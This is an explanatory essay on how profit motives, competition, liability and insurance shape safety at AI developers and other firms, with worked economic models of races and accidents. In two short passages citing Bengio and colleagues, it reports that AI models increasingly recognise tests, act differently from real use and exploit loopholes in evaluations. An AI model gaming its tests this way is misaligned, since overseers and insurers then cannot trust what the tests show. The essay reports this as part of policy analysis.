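# Do Commercial Incentives Undermine Safety, and Can Profit-Driven Technologies Be Repurposed?

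## What do "undermining safety" and "repurposing" mean?

A commercial incentive is any potential gain or loss of money that gives a company a reason to prefer one choice over another. Companies that run ferries, sell medicines or build artificial intelligence (AI) face such incentives when they decide how much to spend on preventing harm. Some incentives favor safety and others favor spending less on it. A shipping line can save money this month by skipping an inspection, but it will lose customers if one of its ships sinks. Economists and safety engineers have long asked whether these incentives, on balance, tend to make dangerous technologies less safe. The question has gained new attention with AI because private companies build most of the leading systems and rely on investors and customers for money.

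Governments, hospitals and volunteers often want a commercial product to do something its owner had little reason to pursue. Repurposing means changing the use, design or control of a technology built for profit so that it serves a public end. A public end is a goal people choose because it benefits people in general, whether or not anyone can profit from it.

### The profit motive, profit pressure and competition

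"Profit", "investors" and "the race" are separate causes, though people arguing about AI safety often blame them together. Removing one may leave the others in place. To tell them apart, suppose a company can run a test before it releases a product. The test costs $1 million and would prevent $3 million of expected harm.

The profit motive is the aim of earning money for a company's owners. Suppose that, of the $3 million in expected harm, only $500,000 would fall on the company, in lost customers and repairs, and the rest would fall on strangers. A company that cares only about profit would skip the test, even if it were rich and had no rivals. The strangers' $2.5 million is an externality, a cost or benefit that falls on people outside a transaction. Liability, the legal duty to pay for harm one has caused, can shift that cost back to the company. If a court would make the company pay the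 full $3 million, running the test would serve its profits. This correction may be weak for AI. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) points out that many potential AI harms fall on third parties, that victims may struggle to trace a harm to a particular design choice, and that responsibility is spread over developers, application builders and users.

Profit pressure is the need to raise earnings or save cash, whether it comes from owners, lenders or weak finances, and it can exist with or without rivals. If the test in this case would instead save the company $2 million of its own money within three years, running it would be profitable, but a company that cannot cover next month's wages cannot wait three years for the return. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025), a study of insurance for AI companies, argues that many of these companies run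 at enormous losses, and that the need to survive probably pushes their care to prevent rare, very large accidents further below the efficient level.

Competition is the presence of rivals who can take customers, investment or the lead. Here the company has both money and patience, but the test would delay the release by a month, and a rival would use that month. The company fears losing the first-mover advantage, the extra market share or lead that comes from releasing before rivals. Rivals are in a race to the bottom when each cuts safety because the others might, and all end up worse off than if they had agreed not to. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) describes a real risk of this among AI companies, and cites the charter in which OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, expressed concern about "a competitive race without time for adequate safety precautions".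 Researchers also use formal models of such races to try to separate the causes. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) splits the motive to race into impatience, the externality of a shared hazard, and the contest itself.

An industry is in a race to the bottom only if competition lowers its safety. Poor safety alone does not show this, since each company might have chosen the same low level without rivals. Competition also does not always lower safety. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) models businesses that buy access to an AI model and bear costs when it behaves unsafely, so the supplier can charge more for a safer one. Competition among these businesses generally raises the supplier's investment in safety.

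### How an AI company earns money

A frontier developer is a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. OpenAI and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, are two examples. Developing a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars in data, computing power and staff, according to Bengio and colleagues. The developer then sells access to the model. Most of Anthropic's revenue comes from businesses that pay by use, measured in "tokens" (small units of the text or other data that a model processes), according to CNA's *Anthropic's IPO* (2026), a report on the company's filing for its first public sale of shares. Subscriptions bring in additional revenue. Just five customers supplied about a quarter of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO prospectus* (2026).

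OpenAI's revenue mix is different. About 100 million people, or 8.5% of ChatGPT's weekly users, pay for it, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Revenue Hits $10 Billion As Losses Mount* (2026). Business customers now provide most of the company's revenue, according to its president, Greg Brockman, cited in *OpenAI заработала рекордные $10 млрд за квартал* (2026). OpenAI has also sold advertising in ChatGPT since February 2026. Its finance chief put that business at $3 billion a year after the November shopping peak, according to EconoTimes' *Sarah Friar Says ChatGPT Ads Reached $3 Billion Annualized Run Rate* (2026). That figure projects a recent pace over twelve months and is not money already earned. Anthropic has no advertising business and plans none, according to Rijo's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows $16.3bn of revenue* (2026).

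These accounts also show why profit pressure should be distinguished from competition. OpenAI took in $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 and made an operating loss of $10.9 billion, according to press reports relayed by PYMNTS. A company losing that much has to keep finding new money. Anthropic's operating loss for the whole first half of the year was $693 million, on revenue of $16.29 billion, and the blogger thezvi notes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that it held $112.4 billion in cash and a further $19.3 billion in short-term investments at the end of June. With that much money, Anthropic could afford to wait, yet thezvi also concludes from the filing that it will slow its development only if the whole industry does. If that reading is right, Anthropic's pace is set by its rivals and has little to do with a shortage of cash.

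The contrast is imperfect because a company can be rich today and still badly need revenue later. CNA reports that Anthropic has committed more than $500 billion to six partners over a decade, and that it must pay much of this whether or not it uses what it has bought.

### Safety practice and safety outcomes

Safety practice is what an organisation does to prevent harm, such as testing, delay, maintenance and disclosure. A safety outcome is the harm that occurs, such as deaths, injuries or incidents.

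A frontier developer does much of its safety work before releasing a model. Testers run benchmarks, which are standard sets of tasks, and check for dangerous capabilities, such as helping with biological weapons. They also try to provoke the model into harmful behaviour, which the industry calls red-teaming. Bengio and colleagues report that in 2025 several companies added safeguards to new models because their tests could not rule out meaningful help to novices who wanted to develop biological weapons. A safety framework is a developer's published policy on which dangers it tests for and what it will do if it finds them. Typically, if a model crosses a capability threshold, the company restricts access or adds protections. Twelve companies published or updated a framework in 2025. The frameworks differ in the dangers they cover, the thresholds they set and the actions that follow, and there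 is still little evidence of how well such measures work in the real world.

A company can cut back on safety for years before any harm shows, partly because engineers usually put several barriers between an ordinary mistake and a disaster. Suppose a plant has three barriers, each of which fails one time in a hundred, independently of the others, and something goes wrong ten times a year. All three barriers then fail together about once in 100,000 years. With only two barriers, a disaster happens about once in 1,000 years, and with only one, about once in ten. A manager who removed the first barrier would see the savings at once and would probably see no extra accident in a whole career, even though a disaster had become a hundred times more likely.

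Real organisations are likely to do worse than this, because the barriers are not independent. In *Risk management in a dynamic society*, Rasmussen (1997) argued that barriers tend to weaken together where pressure to save money dominates. A breach of one barrier has no immediate visible effect, so nobody corrects it, and whether one person's shortcut is safe depends on shortcuts other people have taken elsewhere. His example was the car ferry that capsized off the Belgian port of Zeebrugge in 1987. People in different parts of a shipping company had each tried to cut costs in their own area at different times, and none of them could see the combined result. On Rasmussen's account, the final human error only triggered an accident that these earlier decisions had already set up, and another error would have triggered it later.

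AI adds its own difficulties. Bengio and colleagues observe that companies have less incentive to invest in safety when harms are diffuse, delayed or hard to trace. They also observe that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, so a dangerous capability can go unnoticed. According to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*, Anthropic told investors that new models could develop too quickly for it to evaluate and safeguard them. If that happened, it would be a failure of practice whether or not harm followed.

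Undermining safety means weakening safety practices in a way that raises expected harm, whether or not any harm has occurred yet. When accidents are rare, a decade without one is weak evidence of good practice. A budget cut doesn't prove that safety was undermined either, since a company can save money by dropping a useless test without raising expected harm.

### Less safe than what?

The claim that profit undermines safety is incomplete without an alternative for comparison. Four alternatives are common, and whether a company looks careful or reckless can depend on which one is used.

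Researchers can compare a company's safety when it is under more and less profit pressure, for instance before and after it takes on heavy debt. Most other things stay the same, so this is the best way to find out whether the pressure makes the company less safe. It cannot show that the company was safe enough when the pressure was lower.

A comparison with a nonprofit bears more directly on the profit motive, since a nonprofit has no owners expecting a return. But nonprofits need income, can have rivals, and may serve different people, so a raw difference in accident rates may have little to do with ownership. Public benefit corporations fall between the two forms. They are for-profit companies whose directors must by law weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' returns. Anthropic is one, and its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes a duty to balance stockholders'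 financial interests, the interests of people its conduct materially affects, and the responsible development of advanced AI for humanity's long-term benefit.

State bodies have no private shareholders, and many have no rivals, but they do have budgets and targets. Rasmussen listed Chernobyl, a Soviet state plant, alongside disasters at private firms, and attributed them all to pressure for cost-effectiveness in "an aggressive, competitive environment". A Soviet power station hardly operated in a competitive environment, but it may have faced pressure to be cost-effective. This suggests that pressure to produce more for less can erode safety even when no profit is at stake.

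The most demanding comparison is with the socially best level of care. This is the level at which one more dollar spent on safety would prevent just one dollar of harm, counting harm to everybody. Some accidents can still happen at this level. In the made-up case above, it requires running the test, because the test costs $1 million and prevents $3 million of harm. A company that skips the test falls short even if every nonprofit and ministry would have skipped it too. Economists like this standard for good reason, but nobody can calculate it with much confidence for catastrophic AI risks, because the probabilities are unknown.

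The right comparison depends on what one wants to decide. The case for relieving companies of investor pressure depends on how the same firm would behave with and without that pressure. Anyone who wants a nonprofit or a government to build AI instead has to show that those bodies would do better in practice. The case for regulation rests mainly on the gap between what companies do about safety and what would be best for society. An ordinary company that follows its incentives can leave such a gap, so the case doesn't require companies to be malicious.

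### Three forms of repurposing, and misuse

Repurposing takes three forms:

- **New use.** The product stays the same and people apply it to something else, as when doctors gave dexamethasone, a cheap and long-established steroid, to severely ill Covid-19 patients.
- **New design.** Someone alters the product, as when Italian engineers in 2020 added a 3D-printed valve to a snorkelling mask so that hospitals could use it to help patients breathe.
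- **New control.** Someone other than the owner gains the power to decide, as when Brazil in 2007 authorised copies of the HIV drug efavirenz without the consent of Merck, its patent holder.

One case can combine several forms of repurposing. An open-weight model is an AI model whose trained parameters, the numbers that determine how it responds, others can download and run or alter. A hospital with such a model can choose what to use it for, retrain it on its own material and keep it running if the developer loses interest. A hospital that rents a model over the internet may find a new use for it, but the developer still sets the price and can withdraw the service.

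Misuse also means using a technology in a way its maker did not intend. Bengio and colleagues document criminals using AI systems for scams, blackmail and sexual images of people who never consented. Misuse differs from repurposing in its purpose. The owner's permission does not determine which is which, since Brazil acted against Merck's wishes and a fraudster may be a paying customer. The two are hard to tell apart when people disagree about the purpose itself. A police force that searches advertising data for suspects would say it serves the public, but many of the people in the data would call it surveillance. A good purpose also does not guarantee a good result, so whether a repurposing succeeded has to be judged separately.

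If commercial incentives shape a technology, repurposing it raises the question of whether new owners can undo their effects. Owners can quickly change some terms, such as the price or the presence of advertisements, but other effects are built into the product. If a school takes over a chatbot that a company trained to keep people talking, it also inherits that behaviour and any gaps in the company's testing. The school would need data, engineers and money to fix either.

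## When does a profit-seeking company have reason to be safe?

If a company cares only about money, its spending on safety depends on how much of the harm from an accident it would have to pay for. Economists study this with a model of one firm and one possible accident. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) uses the model to work out what happens when the firm cannot pay.

### One company and one possible accident

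The company spends an amount x on safety. The chance of an accident is p(x), which falls as x rises, though each extra dollar helps less than the one before. If the accident happens, the company pays L. Its expected cost is therefore

x + p(x)L

and it picks the x that makes this sum smallest. At that point, one more dollar of safety spending lowers the expected payment by exactly one dollar.

Suppose p(x) = 0.1e^(−x), with x in millions of dollars. A company that spends nothing runs a 10% risk, and each further million removes about 63% of whatever risk remains. The sum is smallest where e^x = L/10, so the company spends the natural logarithm of L/10, or nothing if L is $10 million or less. Now let the accident do $1,000 million of harm in total, and vary how much of it the company pays (all amounts in millions of dollars):

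| Company pays | Safety spending | Risk of accident | Expected harm to everyone | Spending plus expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 4.6 | 0.1% | 1 | 5.6 |
| 100 | 2.3 | 1% | 10 | 12.3 |
| 10 | 0 | 10% | 100 | 100 |

A company that pays for only a tenth of the harm it causes saves $2.3 million on safety and adds $9 million to the expected harm, yet it has correctly minimised its own costs. The safety budget is also a poor guide to the danger, because spending only halves between the first row and the second, while the risk rises tenfold.

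### A company with too little to lose

Even if a court orders the company to pay the full $1,000 million, a company that owns only $100 million can lose no more than that. It therefore behaves as in the second row of the table and runs a 1% risk. Economists call such a company judgment-proof. Shavell's example is an electric utility with $100 million in assets and a nuclear plant that could cause billions in losses.

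His main model treats care as effort rather than money. If care costs money, each dollar the company spends on safety leaves one dollar less for victims to claim. Accounting for this lowers the company's spending only slightly, from $2.30 million to $2.29 million.

The utility may also build a plant that should not be built. A company that would pay for all the harm builds only if the plant is worth more to it than its safety spending plus its expected payment, which total $5.6 million. For a company with $100 million, that total is $3.3 million, so it would build a plant worth $4 million to its owners even though the plant would cost society $12.3 million in safety spending and expected harm.

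The legal rule also matters. Under strict liability a company pays whenever it causes an accident, while under a negligence rule it pays only if it took less care than the court thinks proper. Suppose the court sets proper care at $4.6 million of spending. Under strict liability, a company with $400 million in assets would spend about $3.7 million on care and expect to pay $1 million in damages, for a total of $4.7 million. Under the negligence rule it would do better to spend the $4.6 million and owe nothing. A company with only $100 million would still spend less on care and risk paying damages, because its expected total would be $3.3 million. Shavell proved that, in general, companies under a negligence rule start to take full care while their assets are still below the harm they could cause. But the court has to know what proper care would have been, and it may not know this for a technology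 that is only a few years old.

One remedy is to let only companies with enough assets take part. Shavell (2005) found that this reduces excessive risk-taking but also keeps some people out of activities that are worth doing. In an example from the earlier paper, a chemical plant could cause millions of dollars in losses, but accidents are so unlikely that the expected loss is only $100,000. A $2 million asset requirement would shut out an owner with less than that, even one who would gladly pay the $100,000. Courts could instead hold a parent company liable, which helps if the parent has money and controls what the subsidiary does. A regulator can order precautions directly if it knows which ones are needed. The threat of prison can deter managers who have little money to lose.

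There is real-world evidence that companies behave as the model predicts. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* cites studies of environmental harm, including one on drilling, as strong evidence of the judgment-proof effect and as a sign that compulsory insurance can improve results.

### When nobody collects

Rich companies can also escape paying. Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan, in *Upgrading the Theory of Tort Law Failures*, distinguish defendants who never reach court from defendants who reach it without enough money. If an accident does $1 billion of harm, a company with a one-in-ten chance of being sued expects to pay $100 million, the same as a company that is certain to be sued but has only $100 million in assets. If the harm is $50 million, the company with limited assets pays all of it, while the one that is rarely sued expects to pay $5 million. Requiring companies to hold more assets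 would not change what the rarely sued company expects to pay.

A payment also matters less to a company if it is due later. At a discount rate of 10% a year, $1,000 million due in twenty years is worth about $149 million today. The company would then spend $2.7 million on safety and accept a risk of 0.67%, nearly seven times the risk it would accept if it had to pay immediately. A company may also expect the government to rescue it or cover the emergency response, which lowers L further.

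A company's managers may not act in its long-term interest. They may put off a recall because lost sales and compensation payments would hurt this year's results, even if waiting would damage the company more. Shareholders can sue managers who do this. According to the American Marketing Association's *The Boeing Lesson* (2024), laws that made such lawsuits harder also made recalls less likely. Better products probably don't explain the drop, since there is no obvious reason why shielding managers from lawsuits would improve products.

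Regulation can fill some of these gaps. Marcus and Bromiley (1988), in *The Rationale for Regulation*, describe three kinds of regulation that back up product liability: controls on how people use a product, restrictions before it goes on sale, and recalls afterwards. They see a need for such rules where courts have trouble measuring the costs of an accident or illness.

### Customers and reputation

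A company can lose money without going to court if its customers leave. The economists Benjamin Klein and Keith Leffler showed in 1981 how the prospect of future sales can keep a seller honest. This works only if the extra money the seller expects to earn from customers who trust it is more than it would gain by cheating them.

Reputation works well against faults that show up quickly, but badly against faults that stay hidden. Suppose customers' trust is worth $10 million a year to a company, and the company could save $20 million a year by secretly cutting safety. Customers leave once they notice. With future money discounted at 10% a year, if customers notice after one year, the company gains $18 million by cheating and loses $91 million in later profits. If they take five years to notice, it gains $76 million and loses $62 million, so cheating pays.

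Researchers have tried to measure the penalty from share prices during product recalls. They estimate how much a company's shares would have moved with the rest of the market and attribute the remaining change to the recall. *The Impact of Product Recalls on the Wealth of Sellers* (Jarrell and Peltzman, 1985) found that shareholders of car and drug companies lost more than the direct cost of the recall, which suggested that investors expected customers to leave or sue. The shares of rival companies also fell.

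The result for cars did not hold up well. Hoffer, Pruitt and Reilly (1988) re-examined it in a paper with the same title, *The Impact of Product Recalls on the Wealth of Sellers*. After reclassifying some of the original data and separating the recalls from other events that could have moved the share price, they found little evidence of a significant loss. Bromiley and Marcus (1989) also found no clear pattern of systematic losses to shareholders, and they doubted that the market is enough to deter dubious behaviour by companies. The penalty looks firmer outside the car industry. Davidson and Worrell (1992), in *The effect of product recall announcements on shareholder wealth*, found that share prices there fell after recall announcements, and fell further when companies replaced the product or refunded the purchase price.

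Even a large fall in the share price after a recall would be ambiguous evidence that reputation makes products safer. Investors react to the recall, which may come long after the company learned of the defect. A car maker that fears this reaction has reason both to build better cars and to keep quiet about defects.

Reputation gives a company the least reason to be safe when the people it harms are not its customers. People who buy a factory's chemicals may never hear that it poisons a river, and those who do may still prefer the lower price. The fall in rivals' share prices suggests that this incentive also weakens if the public judges an industry as a whole. A careless company then keeps all the money it saved on safety, while its careful competitors bear part of the loss from its accident.

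### Insurers who inspect

An insurance company that would have to pay for an accident has a reason to prevent it. In the nineteenth century, steam boilers exploded often enough to support a specialised insurer, the Hartford Steam Boiler Inspection and Insurance Company, founded in Connecticut in 1866. Its engineers examined the boilers it insured, and it could refuse cover for a dangerous one, which gave factory owners a reason to repair a faulty valve before it caused an accident. Explosions later became less common, but it is hard to say how much insurers contributed, because steel, engineering standards and state laws were also improving.

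The one-firm model shows why inspection matters. Suppose the law requires the company with $100 million in assets to insure the full $1,000 million. If the insurer can see how much the company spends on safety, it can set a fair premium of p(x) times $1,000 million. The company then pays for the whole expected harm through its premium, so it spends $4.6 million on safety and $1 million on the premium.

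If the insurer cannot see how much the company spends on safety, the premium stays the same whatever the company spends. The company then spends nothing, and the risk rises to 10%, ten times the risk without insurance. Economists call this weakening of care moral hazard. A fair premium would be $100 million, everything the company owns. Shavell thought insurers could check safety devices fairly easily but might struggle to judge how well a utility trained its operators.

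The company is also unlikely to buy insurance voluntarily. It would pay a total of $5.6 million with visible spending and full insurance, but only $3.3 million if uninsured, because other people would bear the rest of the loss. Proposals to use insurance to improve safety therefore usually include a legal requirement to buy it.

Real-world evidence is mixed. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* describes how American car insurers jointly fund an institute that develops safety technology and rates how well cars survive crashes, which gives buyers information they could not easily get otherwise. It also cites strong evidence that car insurance creates moral hazard.

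Nuclear power is a closer comparison for rare disasters. After the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, American plant operators set up an institute to inspect one another's plants. They also formed a mutual insurer, which is owned by its policyholders. A plant has to belong to the institute to buy the mutual's policy, and inspection results now affect its premiums. This arrangement, backed by the government's power to revoke licences, raised standards across the industry. But the operators already had liability insurance from an ordinary insurer before the accident, so insurance alone was not enough to prevent it.

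### Insuring frontier developers

In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, Cristian Trout uses these cases to argue for compulsory insurance of frontier AI developers. He works for an AI insurance company, which he says did not fund the research.

His argument starts from who gets hurt. If a chatbot invents facts, its users suffer and may switch to another, so developers already have a reason to fix the problem. Insurers such as Munich Re also sell cover for smaller AI failures like this. But customers have little reason to pay extra to prevent a rare catastrophe that injures outsiders. Existing insurance policies also exclude war-like acts, nuclear harm and failures of critical infrastructure, and limit the payout for any single claim.

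Trout would therefore require the few leading developers to carry catastrophe insurance, ideally through a mutual. Each member would help pay for the others' accidents, which would give it a reason to demand good practice from them. The mutual could also fund safety research that every developer would like to use but none wants to pay for alone. Unlike the developers, it would have no stake in which of them released a model first.

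The most obvious limit is a company's ability to pay. Trout estimates that commercial insurers could cover at most about $20 billion for a single company, so he asks whether a bill of that size would bankrupt a developer. Using 2025 finances, he concludes that Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon could pay it and that many startups could not. He thought Anthropic might manage by raising more capital. By June 2026, Anthropic had more than $130 billion in cash and short-term investments, over six times that amount. Trout gives more weight to the race for market share than to a shortage of assets, which he infers is not the industry's main problem.

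That inference depends heavily on the $20 billion figure, which Trout chose because insurers could pay it. An AI catastrophe could cost far more. A $1 trillion catastrophe would cost more than seven times Anthropic's cash and short-term investments, and a $20 billion policy would cover 2% of it. Private insurance would then cover the smallest share of the largest losses, which the company is least able to pay itself. In other work, Trout has proposed that the government insure disasters too large for private insurers and charge developers according to their risk. He accepts that nobody can insure against human extinction, but he expects precautions against smaller catastrophes to make it less likely too.

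An insurer would also need to tell a careful developer from a careless one. A boiler inspector can look for corroded plates, but an AI insurer would have to rely heavily on tests. Bengio and colleagues report that models increasingly recognise tests and exploit loopholes in them. Insurers also have no history of AI catastrophes from which to calculate a premium. Trout finds that insurers in other fields can price known dangers that they understand poorly, but struggle with dangers nobody has thought of.

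Insurers can also save money without making anyone safer. Trout acknowledges that some have helped clients bury damaging information or complete safety checklists that changed little. He thinks clear and strict liability would make such tactics less useful, because the developer would owe damages however good its paperwork looked. If he is right, compulsory insurance would work best with strong liability law and could not replace it.

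### Selling safety for profit

Some people who work on AI safety want businesses to do more of that work. Most specialist safety organisations are nonprofits that depend on a few donors, and losing one can hurt them badly. The FTX Future Fund gave about $32 million to AI safety projects in the roughly six months before the cryptocurrency exchange behind it collapsed in 2022. A company with paying customers is less vulnerable to the loss of a single funder. It also learns quickly whether anyone wants what it makes, and its founders can put their profits into further safety work. Supporters point to cybersecurity, where a large industry grew as break-ins became expensive.

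The comparison with cybersecurity only partly holds, because a bank that pays for protection against hackers is mostly protecting itself. When a frontier developer pays to prevent a catastrophe, most of the benefit goes to other people, so it will spend only as much as its own expected losses justify.

In the model, the developer that pays a tenth of the harm spends $2.3 million on precautions and runs a 1% risk. A safety company now offers it a tool that removes nine-tenths of whatever risk remains. If the developer buys the tool and keeps its own precautions, the risk falls to 0.1%. But those precautions now save it only $0.9 million in expected payments, less than the $2.3 million they cost, so the developer drops them and the risk returns to 1%. The safety company has made a profitable sale, but the public is no safer. The exact cancellation is specific to this model's formula, but a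 company that buys one safeguard will often have less reason to pay for another.

A safety company can do more good if it discovers a danger that the developer had underestimated, because the developer then has a selfish reason to spend more on safety. But the company may not look for such dangers, since customers may prefer a supplier who certifies their models promptly to one who keeps finding problems. Critics also worry that founders will drift towards whatever sells and find good reasons for each step. Sales figures would not show this drift, because they measure what customers want, and customers cannot easily see whether a catastrophe has become less likely.

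Supporters reply that a reputation for trustworthiness can attract customers and that the law can create demand for real safety. In the model, making the developer bear all of the harm instead of a tenth would cut the risk it accepts from 1% to 0.1%, with or without the tool. The tool would then save the developer $2.3 million in reaching that lower risk, and the safety company could profit by making a safer choice cheaper.

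## Does competition make companies less careful?

A company may skip a safety test even if it has no rivals. To find out how competition affects safety, economists compare companies that decide separately with the same companies deciding jointly, or compare a market of a few companies to a market of many.

### Two companies and one test

Two companies are about to launch similar products. Each can finish its safety tests or release early. The table gives one company's profit in millions of dollars, and the other company faces the same choice.

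| | Rival waits | Rival releases early |
|---|---|---|
| Company waits | 50 | 20 |
| Company releases early | 70 | 40 |

If its rival waits, a company earns $70 million by releasing early and $50 million by waiting. If the rival releases early, the company earns $40 million by doing the same and $20 million by waiting. Each company therefore does better by releasing early whatever the other does, and each ends up with $40 million, though each would have earned $50 million if both had waited. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. A promise to wait would not help, because each company would gain $20 million by breaking it.

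Now suppose a company that releases early expects to pay $25 million in fines or damages. Early release then earns $45 million if the rival waits and $15 million if the rival also releases early. Either way, that is $5 million less than waiting would earn, so both companies wait and neither pays the charge. A charge of $15 million would be too small to change either decision, and both companies would release early and pay it.

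These payoffs are made up, and different numbers could give a different answer. In formal models of AI races, the payoffs follow from assumptions about how companies win, how much a disaster would harm them and what they know about each other.

### Racing to finish first

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a skill level and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so the team with the highest skill minus safety wins. The winner's safety level is also the probability that its AI causes no disaster. A team's payoff is 1 if it wins safely, 0 if there is a disaster, and somewhere in between if a rival wins safely, depending on how hostile the teams are to each other.

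Suppose two teams are so hostile that each thinks a rival's victory is as bad as a disaster. They know each other's skill, and one leads by 0.3. If the leader chose a safety level above 0.3, the other team could overtake it by taking no precautions. The leader therefore chooses 0.3 and accepts a 70% chance of disaster. If each team instead valued a rival's safe victory at half its own, the leader could raise its safety level to 0.6. The other team would then have no reason to overtake it, because a dangerous win would be no better than losing to a fairly careful rival.

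Adding teams raises the danger because the best two are likely to be closer in skill. If each team's skill is a random number between 0 and 1 and the teams are fully hostile, the average chance of disaster is 67% with two teams and 83% with five. When skill varies more, the leader tends to have a larger lead and can take more precautions without falling behind.

*Racing to the Precipice* also reports the unexpected result that danger rises when teams know more about their own and each other's capabilities. In the example above, if no team knows any team's skill, including its own, the chance of disaster falls from 67% to 50% with two teams, and from 83% to 80% with five. A team that knows a rival is close behind can work out exactly how much safety it must give up to stay ahead, while a team without that knowledge would have to accept a certain loss of safety for an advantage that may not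 matter.

### More companies sharing the same resources

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) also studies a trade-off between speed and safety, but in its model companies divide limited resources between the two. The companies are racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do a wide range of intellectual work at least as well as people. Spending on speed improves a company's chance of building AGI first, and spending on safety lowers the chance that its AGI causes a catastrophe.

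If the same total resources are spread over more companies, the industry spends more on speed and less on safety. A company benefits from its safety spending only if it wins the race to AGI, which is less likely when it has more competitors. AGI therefore arrives sooner and is more likely to be catastrophic.

The model also has a critical number of companies above which the expected value of building AGI turns negative, yet companies keep racing. To see how this can be rational, suppose AGI has a 50% chance of causing a catastrophe that costs every company 100, and otherwise pays 60 to the company that built it. The builder expects to lose 20, while a company whose rival builds it expects to lose 50. Every company would prefer that nobody built AGI, but if someone is going to, each would rather be the one to do it. UChicago Harris (2026), the policy school where two of the three authors work,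 suggests this helps explain why some AI executives warn about the technology while investing billions in it. Companies in this position may sincerely want a rule that slows everyone down.

Giving each company more resources always brings AGI sooner, but the effect on safety depends on whether the number of companies is above or below the critical number. Below it, more resources can make AGI safer, because companies spend some of the extra resources on safety. A limit on computing power could therefore make AGI less safe in a market with few companies. More resources make AGI more dangerous when the number of companies is above the critical number.

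### Releasing too early, and waiting too long

A company can also learn about a danger by watching what happens to someone else's product. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) includes this in a model of when to release an AI product that may be unsafe.

The model starts with one company and two periods. If the company releases its product in the first period, everyone learns whether it is safe, and the company can withdraw it if it is not. If the company waits, it can run tests that catch some unsafe products. A safe product earns the company 1 in each period and gives its customers a further benefit, C. An unsafe product does harm D to society, and the company pays L of that.

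The company's incentives match society's if it pays L = D/(1 + C), where D is the harm and C is the customers' benefit. If D is 12 and C is 2, the company should pay 4, or a third of the harm. In the one-firm care model of the previous section, the company had to pay for all of the harm. Here the company collects only a third of the product's total benefit, so it would release too cautiously if it paid for all the harm.

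Competition can spoil the timing even if liability is set correctly. Suppose two companies each have a product with a 20% chance of being unsafe, and an unsafe product costs its maker five times one period's profit. Releasing in the first period loses 0.2 on average, since 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 5 = −0.2. If tests are perfect, waiting reveals the same information for free, so the companies would both wait if they chose together. But a company that goes first keeps a larger share of the market even after its rival enters. With an 80% share for the first mover, equal weight on both periods and products that are either both safe or both unsafe, one company's expected profits are:

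| | Rival waits | Rival releases early |
|---|---|---|
| Company waits | 0.40 | 0.16 |
| Company releases early | 0.44 | 0.30 |

As in the opening game, both companies release early and earn less than if they had waited. The shared risk contributes to the race. If the two products' risks were independent, a company that waited would sometimes have the market to itself because its rival's product had failed. With independent risks, a company would wait if it expected its rival to wait, because it would earn about 0.48 by waiting and 0.47 by releasing early. It would still release early if it expected its rival to do so. Choi and colleagues call this a race driven by "fear of missing out". They argue that AI products built by similar methods may share flaws, which makes a race more likely.

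Shared risk can also have the opposite effect if tests are unreliable, making competing companies more cautious than they would be if they acted together. For example, suppose the chance of an unsafe product is 22%, tests catch 80% of unsafe products, and the first mover keeps 60% of the market. Each company would earn 0.23 if both released early and 0.19 if both waited. But a company that waits while its rival releases learns from the rival's release whether its own product is safe, and earns 0.31. Neither company wants to go first, so both wait and earn less than if both had released early.

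For a given first-mover advantage, companies tend to race when the risk is low and to wait longer than would maximize their joint profit when it is somewhat higher. Society may still be better off with that delay if an unsafe product would do great harm to everyone else. When the risk is higher still, no company would release in the first period, with or without competition.

### How much of the speed comes from competition?

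In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, the economist Li Gan tried to estimate how much longer a race would take under a common rule. His model follows three companies from the point where AI can automate machine-learning engineering to the point where it outperforms human scientists in every field. Each company chooses how much of its computing power to use for making AI more capable. Faster research improves its chance of winning a commercial prize but leaves less time to learn how to make the AI safe. A catastrophe at any one company would destroy what all three have at stake.

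When the companies race, this period lasts 18 months and the chance of catastrophe is 75%. A shared rule that maximised their joint payoff would extend the period to 69 months and lower the chance to 6%.

These figures rest on assumptions, not observations of real companies. The 18 months and the 75% come from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan also assumed that racing companies use half their computing power for research, and then adjusted the strength of the contest until the companies in the model chose that share. The model therefore shows how strong the contest would have to be to explain an 18-month race if the other assumptions were right, but it cannot show that competition would produce one.

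The contest would have to be very strong. One point of hazard is roughly a 1% chance of catastrophe when the total is small. Under the common rule, the companies accept another month of delay if it removes 0.25 points, while a racing company accepts it only if it removes about 8.3. Impatience accounts for 0.25 of those 8.3 points. Another 0.5 comes from each company counting only a third of the hazard it creates, and the contest would have to account for the remaining 7.5.

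No single way of dividing the extra risk between the contest and the shared hazard is correct, because each makes the other worse. Removing the contest first cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 12%, which is 91% of the improvement under a common rule. If each company first had to count all the hazard from its own research, the chance would fall to 33%, and removing the contest afterwards would supply only 39% of the improvement. The contest's average share across the two orders is 65%. When Gan repeated the exercise with a 25% chance of catastrophe at full speed, that average fell to 44%. Whether the contest or the shared hazard is the larger cause therefore depends on the chance of catastrophe at full speed, which nobody knows.

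One company's restraint achieves much less than a rule for all companies. If one of the three slows to the pace the rule would set, its rivals cut their research share only from 50% to 35%. The chance of catastrophe falls to 57%, a drop only 27% as large as the rule would bring. UChicago Harris is more hopeful about restraint and reports that competitors should slow down in response to a credible commitment. But in Gan's model, the response depends on the prize. If the prize were smaller relative to what each company would keep anyway, rivals would speed up in response to a slight slowdown.

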